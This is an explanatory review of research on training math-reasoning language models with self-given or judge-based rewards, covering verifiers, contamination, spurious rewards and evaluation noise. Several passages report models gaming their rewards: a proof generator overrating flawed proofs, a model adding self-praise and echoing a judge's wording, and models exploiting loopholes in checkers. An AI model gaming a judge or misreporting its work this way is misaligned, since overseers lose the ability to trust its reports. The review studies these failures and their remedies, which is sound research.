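Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language, which a proof assistant can't read. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a language model to check such proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked human experts to score a sample of the proofs as 0 (fundamentally flawed), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 1 (complete and rigorous). They then used reinforcement learning to train this verifier to list the flaws in a proof and predict the expert's score.

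A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the flaws. Experts therefore scored the verifier's analyses too, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws were real. After they added the meta-verifier's score to the reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, while the verifier's accuracy at scoring proofs stayed the same.

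The next step was to train a generator that writes a proof and then assesses it. Without special training, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors. The researchers therefore rewarded honest self-assessment:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m.$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $m$ is the quality of the written self-assessment. If $m=1$, the rewards are as follows.

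| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw earns more than hiding it, and fixing it earns more still.

In each iteration, the researchers trained the verifier first and used it as the starting point for the generator. The next verifier started from a model that could both write and grade proofs. This is close to a model grading itself, but people set the grading standard. In the last two iterations, automatic labels replaced the experts' labels. The system sampled many analyses of each new proof and used meta-verification to confirm the flaws they reported. If enough confirmed analyses gave the same lowest score, the proof received that score, and if no reported flaw was confirmed, it received a 1. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with expert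 judgments, but two iterations are too few to show how long the verifier could keep improving without people.

The final model also used its checking ability to put more compute into hard problems. It wrote 64 proofs for each problem and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of the analyses from the checks, and wrote 512 revised proofs. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. If the model also checked every revised proof 64 times, a problem that needed all 16 rounds took about half a million checks.

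Human experts graded the model's best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. It also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, but that result is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and the generator was trained to satisfy that verifier. The competition results depended on expert labels, learned self-assessment and a lot of test-time compute, so they don't show how much the self-assessment contributed.

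### When the model's verdict is the whole reward

He et al. tested self-checking without expert labels on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5. They trained two small Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote an expression. In a second prompt, they asked it to check the arithmetic and the use of the numbers, then answer true or false.

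The rest of the paper shows that the model's own verdict set the reward, although one sentence in the method's description seems to say that a scoring program did. The paper calls the verdict the "proxy reward used during training" and lists training on the program's score as a separate condition. It also reports that the accuracy of the self-given reward fell during training and later settled above 50%, whereas a reward from the scoring program would have been correct throughout. The method is therefore judge-based, and the scoring program only measured the results, although the paper classes the reward as external because checking a solution is easier than finding one.

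Even so, the method did not collapse. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking, but they recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. Both models also ended up more accurate than when trained with a confidence reward. A small training set can't easily explain the lack of collapse, since agreement training had collapsed on as few as 512 questions.

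The result depended on how well the model could follow the checking instructions. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B learned with only one of two checking prompts. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to over 80%. A model's own checks can therefore be enough to train it when each one is a short calculation it can already do. This is weak evidence that they would be enough for tasks such as judging an essay or a long proof, where checking is much harder.

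### Self-judgment in released models

Large released models use self-judgment mainly where no program can check the answer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, a trillion-parameter model released in 2025, was trained partly by scoring its own answers against written criteria on tasks such as writing research reports. The same stage of training also included tasks with verifiable rewards. *Born To Be Agentic*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that rewards on mathematics and coding problems came from existing solutions or unit tests, not from the model's own grading. Kimi K2's benchmark scores reflect the whole mixture, so the effect of self-judgment alone can't be determined from them.

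A model can also learn wording that raises a judge's score. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models to predict what a computer system would return after an action, such as the text a terminal shows after a command. A language model judged each prediction on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency. The model being trained learned to add praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its score without making the predictions better.

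The team used three remedies. First, they combined the judge's score with a program's right-or-wrong check, in a ratio of nine to one. Second, they told the judge to require an exact match wherever only one output was correct, such as the contents of a file, so the model earned no reward for praising itself there. Third, they showed the judge only the marked prediction and removed the model's reasoning, where it could also have praised itself. Only the first remedy bases part of the reward on something other than the judge's score, while the other two reduce the model's ability to influence that score.

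### How much outside checking is enough?

A small amount of outside checking can keep an agreement reward from failing. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the model earned a reward for the majority answer only if a proof assistant confirmed it. For one model, average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 35.40%, compared with 35.56% when training on known answers. This worked even though the system first had to translate each answer into a formal statement, and only 84.5% of the answers it approved were right.

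Which problems are checked also matters. In another study, supplying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. In a third study, only 25% to 39% of the answers the checker approved were right. Giving the approved answers more weight in the vote still improved on plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding every answer the checker rejected made results worse.

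A model that learns to exploit flaws in its usual checker can need much more outside checking. In experiments with deliberately planted loopholes, some loopholes made learning stall. With a fully reliable checker at every tenth step, learning slowed instead of stalling. Other loopholes caused collapse unless the reliable checker was used at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trick that had exploited the faulty checker.

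## Did the reward cause the gain, or did the benchmark?

Most of the results for agreement and confidence rewards come from Qwen models tested on MATH-500, AMC and AIME. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such gains depend on the reward by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards. A reward assigned by coin toss raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers.

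| Which answers earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, from 49.4% |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers matching the original model's majority vote | 27.1 points |
| Answers matching a majority vote known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| Any answer, with a probability of one half | 21.4 points |
| Any answer with something written in a box | 13.8 points |

The majority-vote reward produced a 27.1-point gain, only 5.7 points more than a reward assigned by coin toss. Without that comparison, a reader would credit the vote with the whole gain, although a random reward could produce most of it.

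Other model families behaved differently. OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved clearly only when correct answers earned the reward, and random rewards left Llama models no better or made them worse. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models and often found no gain outside the Qwen family, although the original TTRL paper had reported gains on Llama and Mistral models. Llama also seems to tolerate wrong rewards less well than Qwen. In the experiment with reversed rewards that Gupta and Joshi review, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at an error rate of 30%, while Qwen2.5-7B withstood 40%.

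The age of the test mattered too. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which contains questions written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### Had the model seen the questions?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination by giving models only the first part of a question. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which could continue in many ways. Qwen2.5-7B supplied the exact missing words, about whether $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question about divisors.

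The table shows how often each model completed a question word for word from its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when given only 60% of each question's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. In the same test on LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%.

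This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained many of the older questions, probably with solutions. It doesn't show how much of the model's score depends on memorization, since a model can have memorized a question and still work out the answer. A completion rate of zero doesn't rule out contamination either, because a model trained only on a paraphrase of a question would also score zero. A better guarantee is that the question was published after the model's training data was collected.

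### Fresh arithmetic

To get questions that no model could have seen, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of a given length and tested it on 300 others. The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never be earned. They gave partial credit instead:

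$$r = 1 - 0.5\min\big(|a-b|,\,1\big) - 0.5\min\Big(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\Big),$$

where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the right one and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 6,490.42 and the model writes 6,490, the reward is 0.79.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily on both 5-step and 10-step problems and ended up above the original model's best score in 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most a marginal gain, which faded as the problems got longer. With inverted rewards, accuracy collapsed.

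Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not general mathematical ability, explains the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. Their experiment supports this conclusion, but it changes the type of task as well as the novelty of the questions. It uses long decimal arithmetic instead of competition mathematics, and the habits that random rewards strengthen may be less useful for arithmetic.

### An unsuitable prompt

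Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score of 49.4% is surprisingly low if it had memorized so many answers, and it scored higher than that on incomplete questions. Much of the explanation is the chat template, the markers and standing instructions that a program adds around a user's question. The base model was trained on ordinary text without these markers, and Wu and colleagues found that adding them sharply lowered its accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model already had without the template.

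Changing the prompt can raise accuracy nearly as much as random rewards, without any training. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a prompt unrelated to mathematics, made up of the kind of placeholder text designers use to fill a page, beat Qwen's default prompt by 19.4 points on MATH-500.

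### Can clipping turn noise into a signal?

Prompt format explains what the model could recover, but not how random rewards helped it do so. GRPO compares each answer with the group average, so random rewards raise each token's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues attribute the net effect to clipping, a rule that keeps each update small.

With the usual clipping threshold of 0.2, GRPO ignores further upward pushes on a token once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and further downward pushes once it has fallen by more than 20%. Pushes in the opposite direction still count, so they bring the token back into the permitted band. In Wu and colleagues' two examples, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6 and can be corrected in either direction, while a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach,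 so it can only be corrected upwards. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely whatever the reward, which sharpens the model's output without any information about which answers are good.

One habit that became more common in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, which was never run. The model wrote a program and then predicted its output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. Format rewards stopped helping when Shao and colleagues withheld them from answers that contained Python, which suggests that writing code helped cause the gain.

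When the team disabled clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable improvement, although single runs could still rise or fall by chance. Using the same model and training questions, however, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that runs without clipping often improved and some runs with clipping got worse. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping.

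That ratio doesn't rule out clipping as the cause. Under random rewards the ordinary signal averages out to zero, but the correction always pushes in the same direction, so even a small correction could outweigh the signal over hundreds of updates. The unclipped runs that improved are better evidence against the clipping explanation. Shao and colleagues still give clipping as the explanation in the 2026 revision of their paper.

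### Looking for memorised answers inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of memorisation in the network itself. It tracked the perplexity of Qwen2.5-Math-7B during training that rewarded incorrect answers. Perplexity is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the answers fell while that of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. The Qwen model was getting worse at predicting the questions but better at predicting the answers, as one would expect if it were retrieving the answers from memory.

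Yan and colleagues then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, a layer at a time, to see where the new accuracy came from. Copying the output of the MLP blocks, which store much of what a model has learned, restored far more accuracy than copying that of the attention heads. The effect stayed strong through layers 18 to 20 and dropped abruptly at layer 21. This pattern did not appear in Llama. They could also raise or lower the Qwen model's scores on the contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons.

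These interventions show that part of the network controls the gain, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. It is less certain that the gain consists of memorised answers. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but this could also happen if the model had only learned to present its answer properly. They also treated MinervaMath, a set of science and mathematics problems, as contaminated, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of the set's questions in Wu and colleagues' audit.

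The results on LiveMathBench suggest that format has a separate effect. Accuracy rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

### Gains beyond Qwen

Contamination of Qwen can't fully explain the gains if other models improve too. Chen, Li and colleagues gave random rewards to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the answers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In a run without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the updates grew too large and training broke down. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model that may also have seen the test, did not improve similarly. They conclude that random rewards help a model if it is already strong on the questions.

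The Llama result is weaker than it first seems, because Chen, Li and colleagues note that the model's base and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. Their mathematical argument also has a gap. If $n_c$ of $G$ answers are right, random rewards lose on average

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

of the push towards right answers that correct rewards would have given. With 16 answers, the loss is 3 when 12 are right, but it is also 3 when only 4 are right. In both cases it equals the entire push, so what remains averages zero. A further theorem shows that, for strong models, more of the loss comes from failing to reward right answers than from rewarding wrong ones. This may explain why strong models suffer less from bad luck, but not why they improve.

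Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the strength of the model from the quality of its answers. They tested OLMo 2 7B, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout its training, on synthetic arithmetic problems. They used one checkpoint from the end of general pretraining and another from slightly later, after the developers had switched to a mixture with more task-focused data. Both checkpoints learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

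| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. Leaked test questions can't explain it either, because the problems were synthetic. However, individual runs varied widely around the averages. In the best run, the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80.0%.

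In another experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and end with a number in a set format, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random tokens contain no mathematics to learn from, so the model had probably learned to follow the instruction more reliably.

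These results fit a broader explanation that training with random rewards helps a model that already has a good way of answering but seldom uses it under the test's prompt. Remembered solutions are probably a large part of what the training brings out in Qwen on MATH-500, but it must bring out something else in OLMo on synthetic arithmetic.

### How much can chance move a score?

Even on clean questions, a small test may be too noisy to show a gain. If a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly and answers $n$ questions once each, the standard error of its score is

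$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 40% accuracy on the 30 questions of one year's AIME, the standard error of a score is $\sqrt{0.24/30}$, or about 9 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 22% to 58%. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is nearly 13 points, so a gain would have to be about 25 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 500 questions, the standard error of a single score is 2.2 points.

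Sampling several answers per question helps up to a point. Let $V$ be the variance of the success rates across questions, and $W$ the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the success rate on question $i$. With $k$ answers to each question, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V + W/k}{n}}.$$

Suppose a model succeeds 70% of the time on half the AIME questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Then $V$ is 0.09 and $W$ is 0.15. The standard error is 8.9 points with one answer per question, 5.9 with ten and 5.5 with 64. More answers per question can't reduce it much further, because 30 questions are a small sample of all the questions the examiners might have set. If two models answer the same questions, some of this remaining error cancels when their scores are compared.

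Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured this noise by testing nine models with 20 random seeds each. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points across seeds, and varied most on AIME 2024 and AMC. Changing the temperature shifted scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware shifted AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

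### What re-evaluations found

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under one set of conditions. Several teams had applied reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but their gains on AIME 2024 were all within the range that the model's scores varied by chance before this training. Reinforcement learning did help Qwen2.5-Math models, though they often remained behind Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions. Many of the trained models also did markedly worse on AIME 2025, with Open-Reasoner-Zero a consistent exception. The results show that the usual tests are unreliable, but they don't test self-rewarding training directly, because these models had learned from rewards for correct answers.

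Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards, with Qwen's official figures and those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers had understated how good the model was before training, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the properly measured original. The comparison isn't always like for like, because some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, which the trained models didn't get. Chandak and colleagues reply that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without any training.

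Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint is another source of false gains. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate the effect for an original model and 99 candidates that are all equally good. If the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will exceed the original's by an average of 2.51 standard errors. In the AIME example, with one answer per question, the standard error from sampling alone is 7.1 points, so the apparent gain would average about 18 points.

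The three researchers also examined how often studies guard against such mistakes. In October 2026 they collected papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and found 90 that apply it to their own systems. This set is broader than self-rewarding training, since many of the systems rewrite their prompts or tools instead of their weights. In 20 of the 90, the system's own judgment provided at least part of the feedback.

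| Evidence reported | Share of the 90 studies |
|---|---|
| Any test beyond the tasks used in development | 90% |
| A test on tasks that played no part in selection | 60% |
| A comparison with an equal budget | 37% |
| Two or more full reruns, each properly tested | 22% |
| A null control, such as shuffled feedback | 19% |

The true figures may be lower. An AI assistant did most of the classification, and when a person independently classified a random sample, a third reader agreed with the person in 174 of the 177 cases where the two differed. The corrected sample includes 22 of these studies, of which 45% used tasks that had played no part in selection and 14% tested reruns.

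The audit also describes a self-play experiment in which the share of answers that a model's own judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy on a hidden test stayed at 20%.

### The controls a credible claim needs

To show that a self-given reward made a model more capable, researchers would need to provide:

- the original model's score with the best of several prompts, using the same temperature, token limit and method of extracting answers as for the trained model;
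- training runs of the same length with random rewards and with format rewards, because a gain that these also produce is no evidence for the reward being tested;
- results from at least one model family other than Qwen;
- a test with newly generated questions or questions written after the model's training data ended, and a partial-question audit of any older test;
- enough questions to detect the claimed gain (at 40% accuracy with one answer per question, about 770 for a 5-point difference to equal two standard errors);
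- several complete training runs, since retesting one trained model says nothing about whether the training would work again;
- a checkpoint chosen in advance or on separate questions;
- a grader that doesn't share the biases of the judge used in training, if the test has no answer key;
- a comparison with the original model given the same total compute, for example to sample more answers and vote.

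## Do self-trained models do better on harder and different tasks?

Program-generated logic puzzles avoid some of the weaknesses of MATH-500 and AIME. Every puzzle has a known answer, new ones take almost no effort to generate, and the program can make them harder in a controlled way. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) uses such puzzles to test how close self-rewarding training comes to training on true answers, and whether training on small puzzles helps with larger ones.

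### Knights and knaves

Everyone in a knights-and-knaves puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. In an example from a talk on the same work by Rashtchian, Qi and colleagues, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, and both halves of his statement would be false. But an "if and only if" statement with two false halves is true, and a knave can't say anything true. So Zoey must be a knave, and Oliver must be a knight.

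A puzzle with $n$ people has $2^n$ possible answers, so two people give 4 and eight give 256. Qi and colleagues trained models mainly on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. An answer counted as correct only if it was right about every person.

They compared four kinds of self-training, all with judge-based rewards and DPO:

- Single-round verification: the model writes eight solutions to each puzzle and judges each one 16 times. With a threshold of 0.6, a solution counts as correct if at least ten verdicts say so and as wrong if at most six do. The method drops anything in between.
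- Revision: the model criticises its solution and rewrites it, up to four times. If its verdict changes from "incorrect" to "correct", the two versions form a training pair.
- Iteration: the model repeats single-round verification on the same puzzles, for up to three rounds.
- Curriculum: the model trains on puzzles with two or three people, then on puzzles with four or five.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the model's verdicts with true labels. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google.

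| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Self-training, one round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Self-training, revision | 75.8 | 46.4 | 17.1 | 42.2 |
| Self-training, three rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Self-training, two-round curriculum | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| True labels, one round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
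| True labels, two-round curriculum | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

### How much is lost without true labels?

Qi and colleagues put the gap between self-training and training on true labels at 8 to 13 points. They compare every kind of self-training with the 53.3% score, which took two rounds of true labels, the second on larger puzzles. After one round of each, the gap is 5.9 points (40.7% against 46.6%), or 4.4 with revision. Between the two-round curricula, it is 8.5 points. In both the one-round and two-round comparisons, single-round verification delivered about 62% of the improvement that true labels did. This slightly overstates the benefit of self-training, because its scores are the best of several thresholds. With the worst threshold for the second round, the self-trained curriculum reached only 40.1%.

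Training on small puzzles improved accuracy on large ones. After one round of self-training on puzzles with two or three people, accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people rose from 10.3% to 17.5%, about 65% of the improvement from training on true labels. On puzzles of the size used in training, self-training achieved 54% of the improvement from true labels. Self-training therefore helped less than true labels did, but the relative shortfall was no larger on hard puzzles than on easy ones.

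Self-training also helped more before a round of training with true labels than after one. A round of self-training followed by a round with true labels on larger puzzles reached 53.3%, the same as two rounds with true labels. In the opposite order, the best result was 48.0%, only 1.4 points more than the round with true labels had achieved alone.

### Larger, smaller and different models

Gemma 3 12B came much closer to the result with true labels. It rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with revision, compared with 53.6% after one round of true labels. That 0.8-point difference is within the variation between repeated tests. Qi and colleagues describe this as 98.5% of the true-label performance, but that figure includes what the model could already do before training. Revision produced 87% of the improvement that true labels did. Qi and colleagues did not report a second round of true labels for this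 model, the round in which the 4B model's gap widened.

Self-training failed on Gemma 3 1B. Accuracy rose from 7.8% to 8.4% with the best threshold and fell with the other three, while training with true labels raised it to 12.5%. Random guessing would score about 7% on this test, so the 1B model could hardly solve the puzzles, and it was no better at judging solutions. On a balanced sample of 100, it was right 51% of the time and accepted only 32% of the correct solutions. The 4B model was right only 55% of the time, but it accepted 52% of the correct solutions, which gave it more good examples to learn from. After a round of self-training, it was right 72% of the time.

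Factors other than model size also matter. Self-training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 17.3% to 19.4%, while training with true labels raised it to 30.6%, so self-training delivered only about 16% of the improvement that true labels did. Qi and colleagues present this as the same pattern as in Gemma, but the shortfall is far larger in Qwen.

### Did the model learn to solve new puzzles?

Three rounds of self-training raised the 4B model's pass@1 on the puzzles from 31.0% to 44.1%, while pass@32 barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH-500, pass@1 rose from 75.8% to 78.3% and pass@32 from 93.8% to 94.0%. Qi and colleagues conclude that self-training mostly makes the model more confident in solutions it could already reach, as the theory of sharpening predicts.

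The result fits that conclusion, but pass@32 is a weak test of it here. Small puzzles have so few possible answers that random guessing would solve about 60% of the whole set within 32 attempts. On MATH-500, the starting score was 94%, which left little room to improve. The researchers also didn't report pass@32 for training with true labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether better labels would have widened the range of puzzles the model could solve.

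### Open-ended questions

The gains were much smaller when the training questions were more varied. Qi and colleagues used 20,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and science questions whose answers a program can't check. The figures are percentages. TabMWP is a set of word problems about tables.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Hardest MATH problems | TabMWP | Knights and knaves |
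|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.2 → 89.0 | 75.8 → 77.4 | 53.7 → 55.1 | 84.5 → 87.4 | 31.0 → 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2 → 90.6 | 73.5 → 76.0 | 49.7 → 51.5 | 91.9 → 92.3 | 18.1 → 17.6 |

Doubling the number of examples for Gemma to 40,000 brought little further improvement and lowered its scores on TabMWP and the puzzles. The researchers suspect that a model can't reliably tell a sound open-ended solution from a plausible but flawed one. The model also had less to gain on MATH-500, where pass@32 exceeded pass@1 by only 18 points before training, compared with 47 on the puzzles.

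The same paper compares these results with Absolute Zero, in which Python checks the model's answers to its own coding tasks, and with Intuitor, which rewards confidence. On MATH-500, the self-trained Qwen model scored 76.0%, slightly above Intuitor's 75% and Absolute Zero's 74.4%. On the puzzles, it scored 17.6% and Absolute Zero scored 5.1%. Qi and colleagues warn that the comparisons are not "fully controlled". Their training started from an instruction-tuned model, while the other two methods started from base models. The instruction-tuned model had scored 18.1% on the puzzles before any self-training, so the whole lead there came from the starting model.

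### Can reinforcement learning add abilities at all?

Whether self-rewarding training can teach a model to solve new problems depends partly on whether reinforcement learning can do so even with correct rewards. Yue and colleagues argue that it usually can't, because original models overtake trained ones when both get many attempts. In one model they followed during training, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. On AIME 2024, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that a trained model solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on a small scale. Within 64 attempts, the original model could solve all 29 GSM8K problems that training had fixed.

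One reply is that most training runs are too short. The 2025 paper *ProRL* argues that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the original model missed even with extensive sampling, according to a summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026).

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) tested both positions on 1,060 competition problems, chosen to exclude questions from one model's training set. The table shows how many percentage points each trained model was ahead of its original.

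| Trained model | Lead at pass@1 | Lead at pass@128 | Statistically supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

The long-trained ProRL model does fall behind its original, but reinforcement learning doesn't always cause a crossing. Yang also found that much of the earlier evidence was statistically weak. Of nine public models tested at the usual token limits, only one showed a significant crossing. That result was narrow, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Many of these tests had little power to detect a small loss, so they may have missed some crossings.

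The token limit can also determine whether the curves cross. They did not cross at 8,000 tokens per answer, where DeepScaleR's original model hit the limit on 30.6% of its attempts and DeepScaleR on 12.2%, but they did cross at 32,000 tokens.

### Why the curves cross

An average score may not show that a model improved on some problems and got worse on others. Before the training that produced ProRL-1.5B, the model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none.

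This split explains how pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. With 256 attempts per problem, it has a 92% chance of solving each one. If training raises the success rate to 7% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, average pass@1 rises from 1% to 3.5%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

In Yang's data, training helped with hard problems on average. The loss at large $k$ came from 2–3% of the problems, where the trained model had settled on one wrong answer, often the original model's most common mistake. It usually failed to recover even when Yang gave it up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. The rewards in these experiments were based on known answers, and an agreement reward would presumably make such mistakes more common.

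*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the trade-off. It assumes that a model uses the same set of solution strategies for all questions, and that training makes some strategies more common at the expense of others. If different strategies suit different questions, every update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one question. The curves cross if the success rate falls on the hardest questions. The theorem doesn't apply when one strategy helps on every question, for example if the model only has to learn to finish its answers.

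### The starting model matters

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved during pretraining. This raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When they first trained the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that the supervised stage causes the drop in pass@32. But 32 attempts may be too few to reveal a loss that appears with more attempts. Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with four versions of GRPO, and all four fell behind the original only at around 200 attempts, then stayed behind up to 4,096. A model given only supervised training stayed ahead throughout. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had also gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and the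 original models still overtook them.

According to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), the answer depends on whether the starting model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out the separate steps. If it can do both, training makes existing solutions more common. If it can do the steps but rarely combines them, training may teach it to combine them. In an earlier experiment that Qu reviews, researchers taught a model two functions, $f$ and $g$, but withheld $f(g(x))$, and reinforcement learning then taught it to combine them. If the model can't do the steps, it needs other training first.

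In Qu's own experiments with three small models, a model that could reliably carry out every step still failed to improve if it never produced a complete solution during training, because it never received a reward. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps was enough to get reinforcement learning started.

Individual steps are easier to examine in chess, because a program can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning on easy puzzles mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, which is more than sharpening in the usual sense. But it strengthened wrong moves too, and pass@16 stayed almost flat for the larger models.

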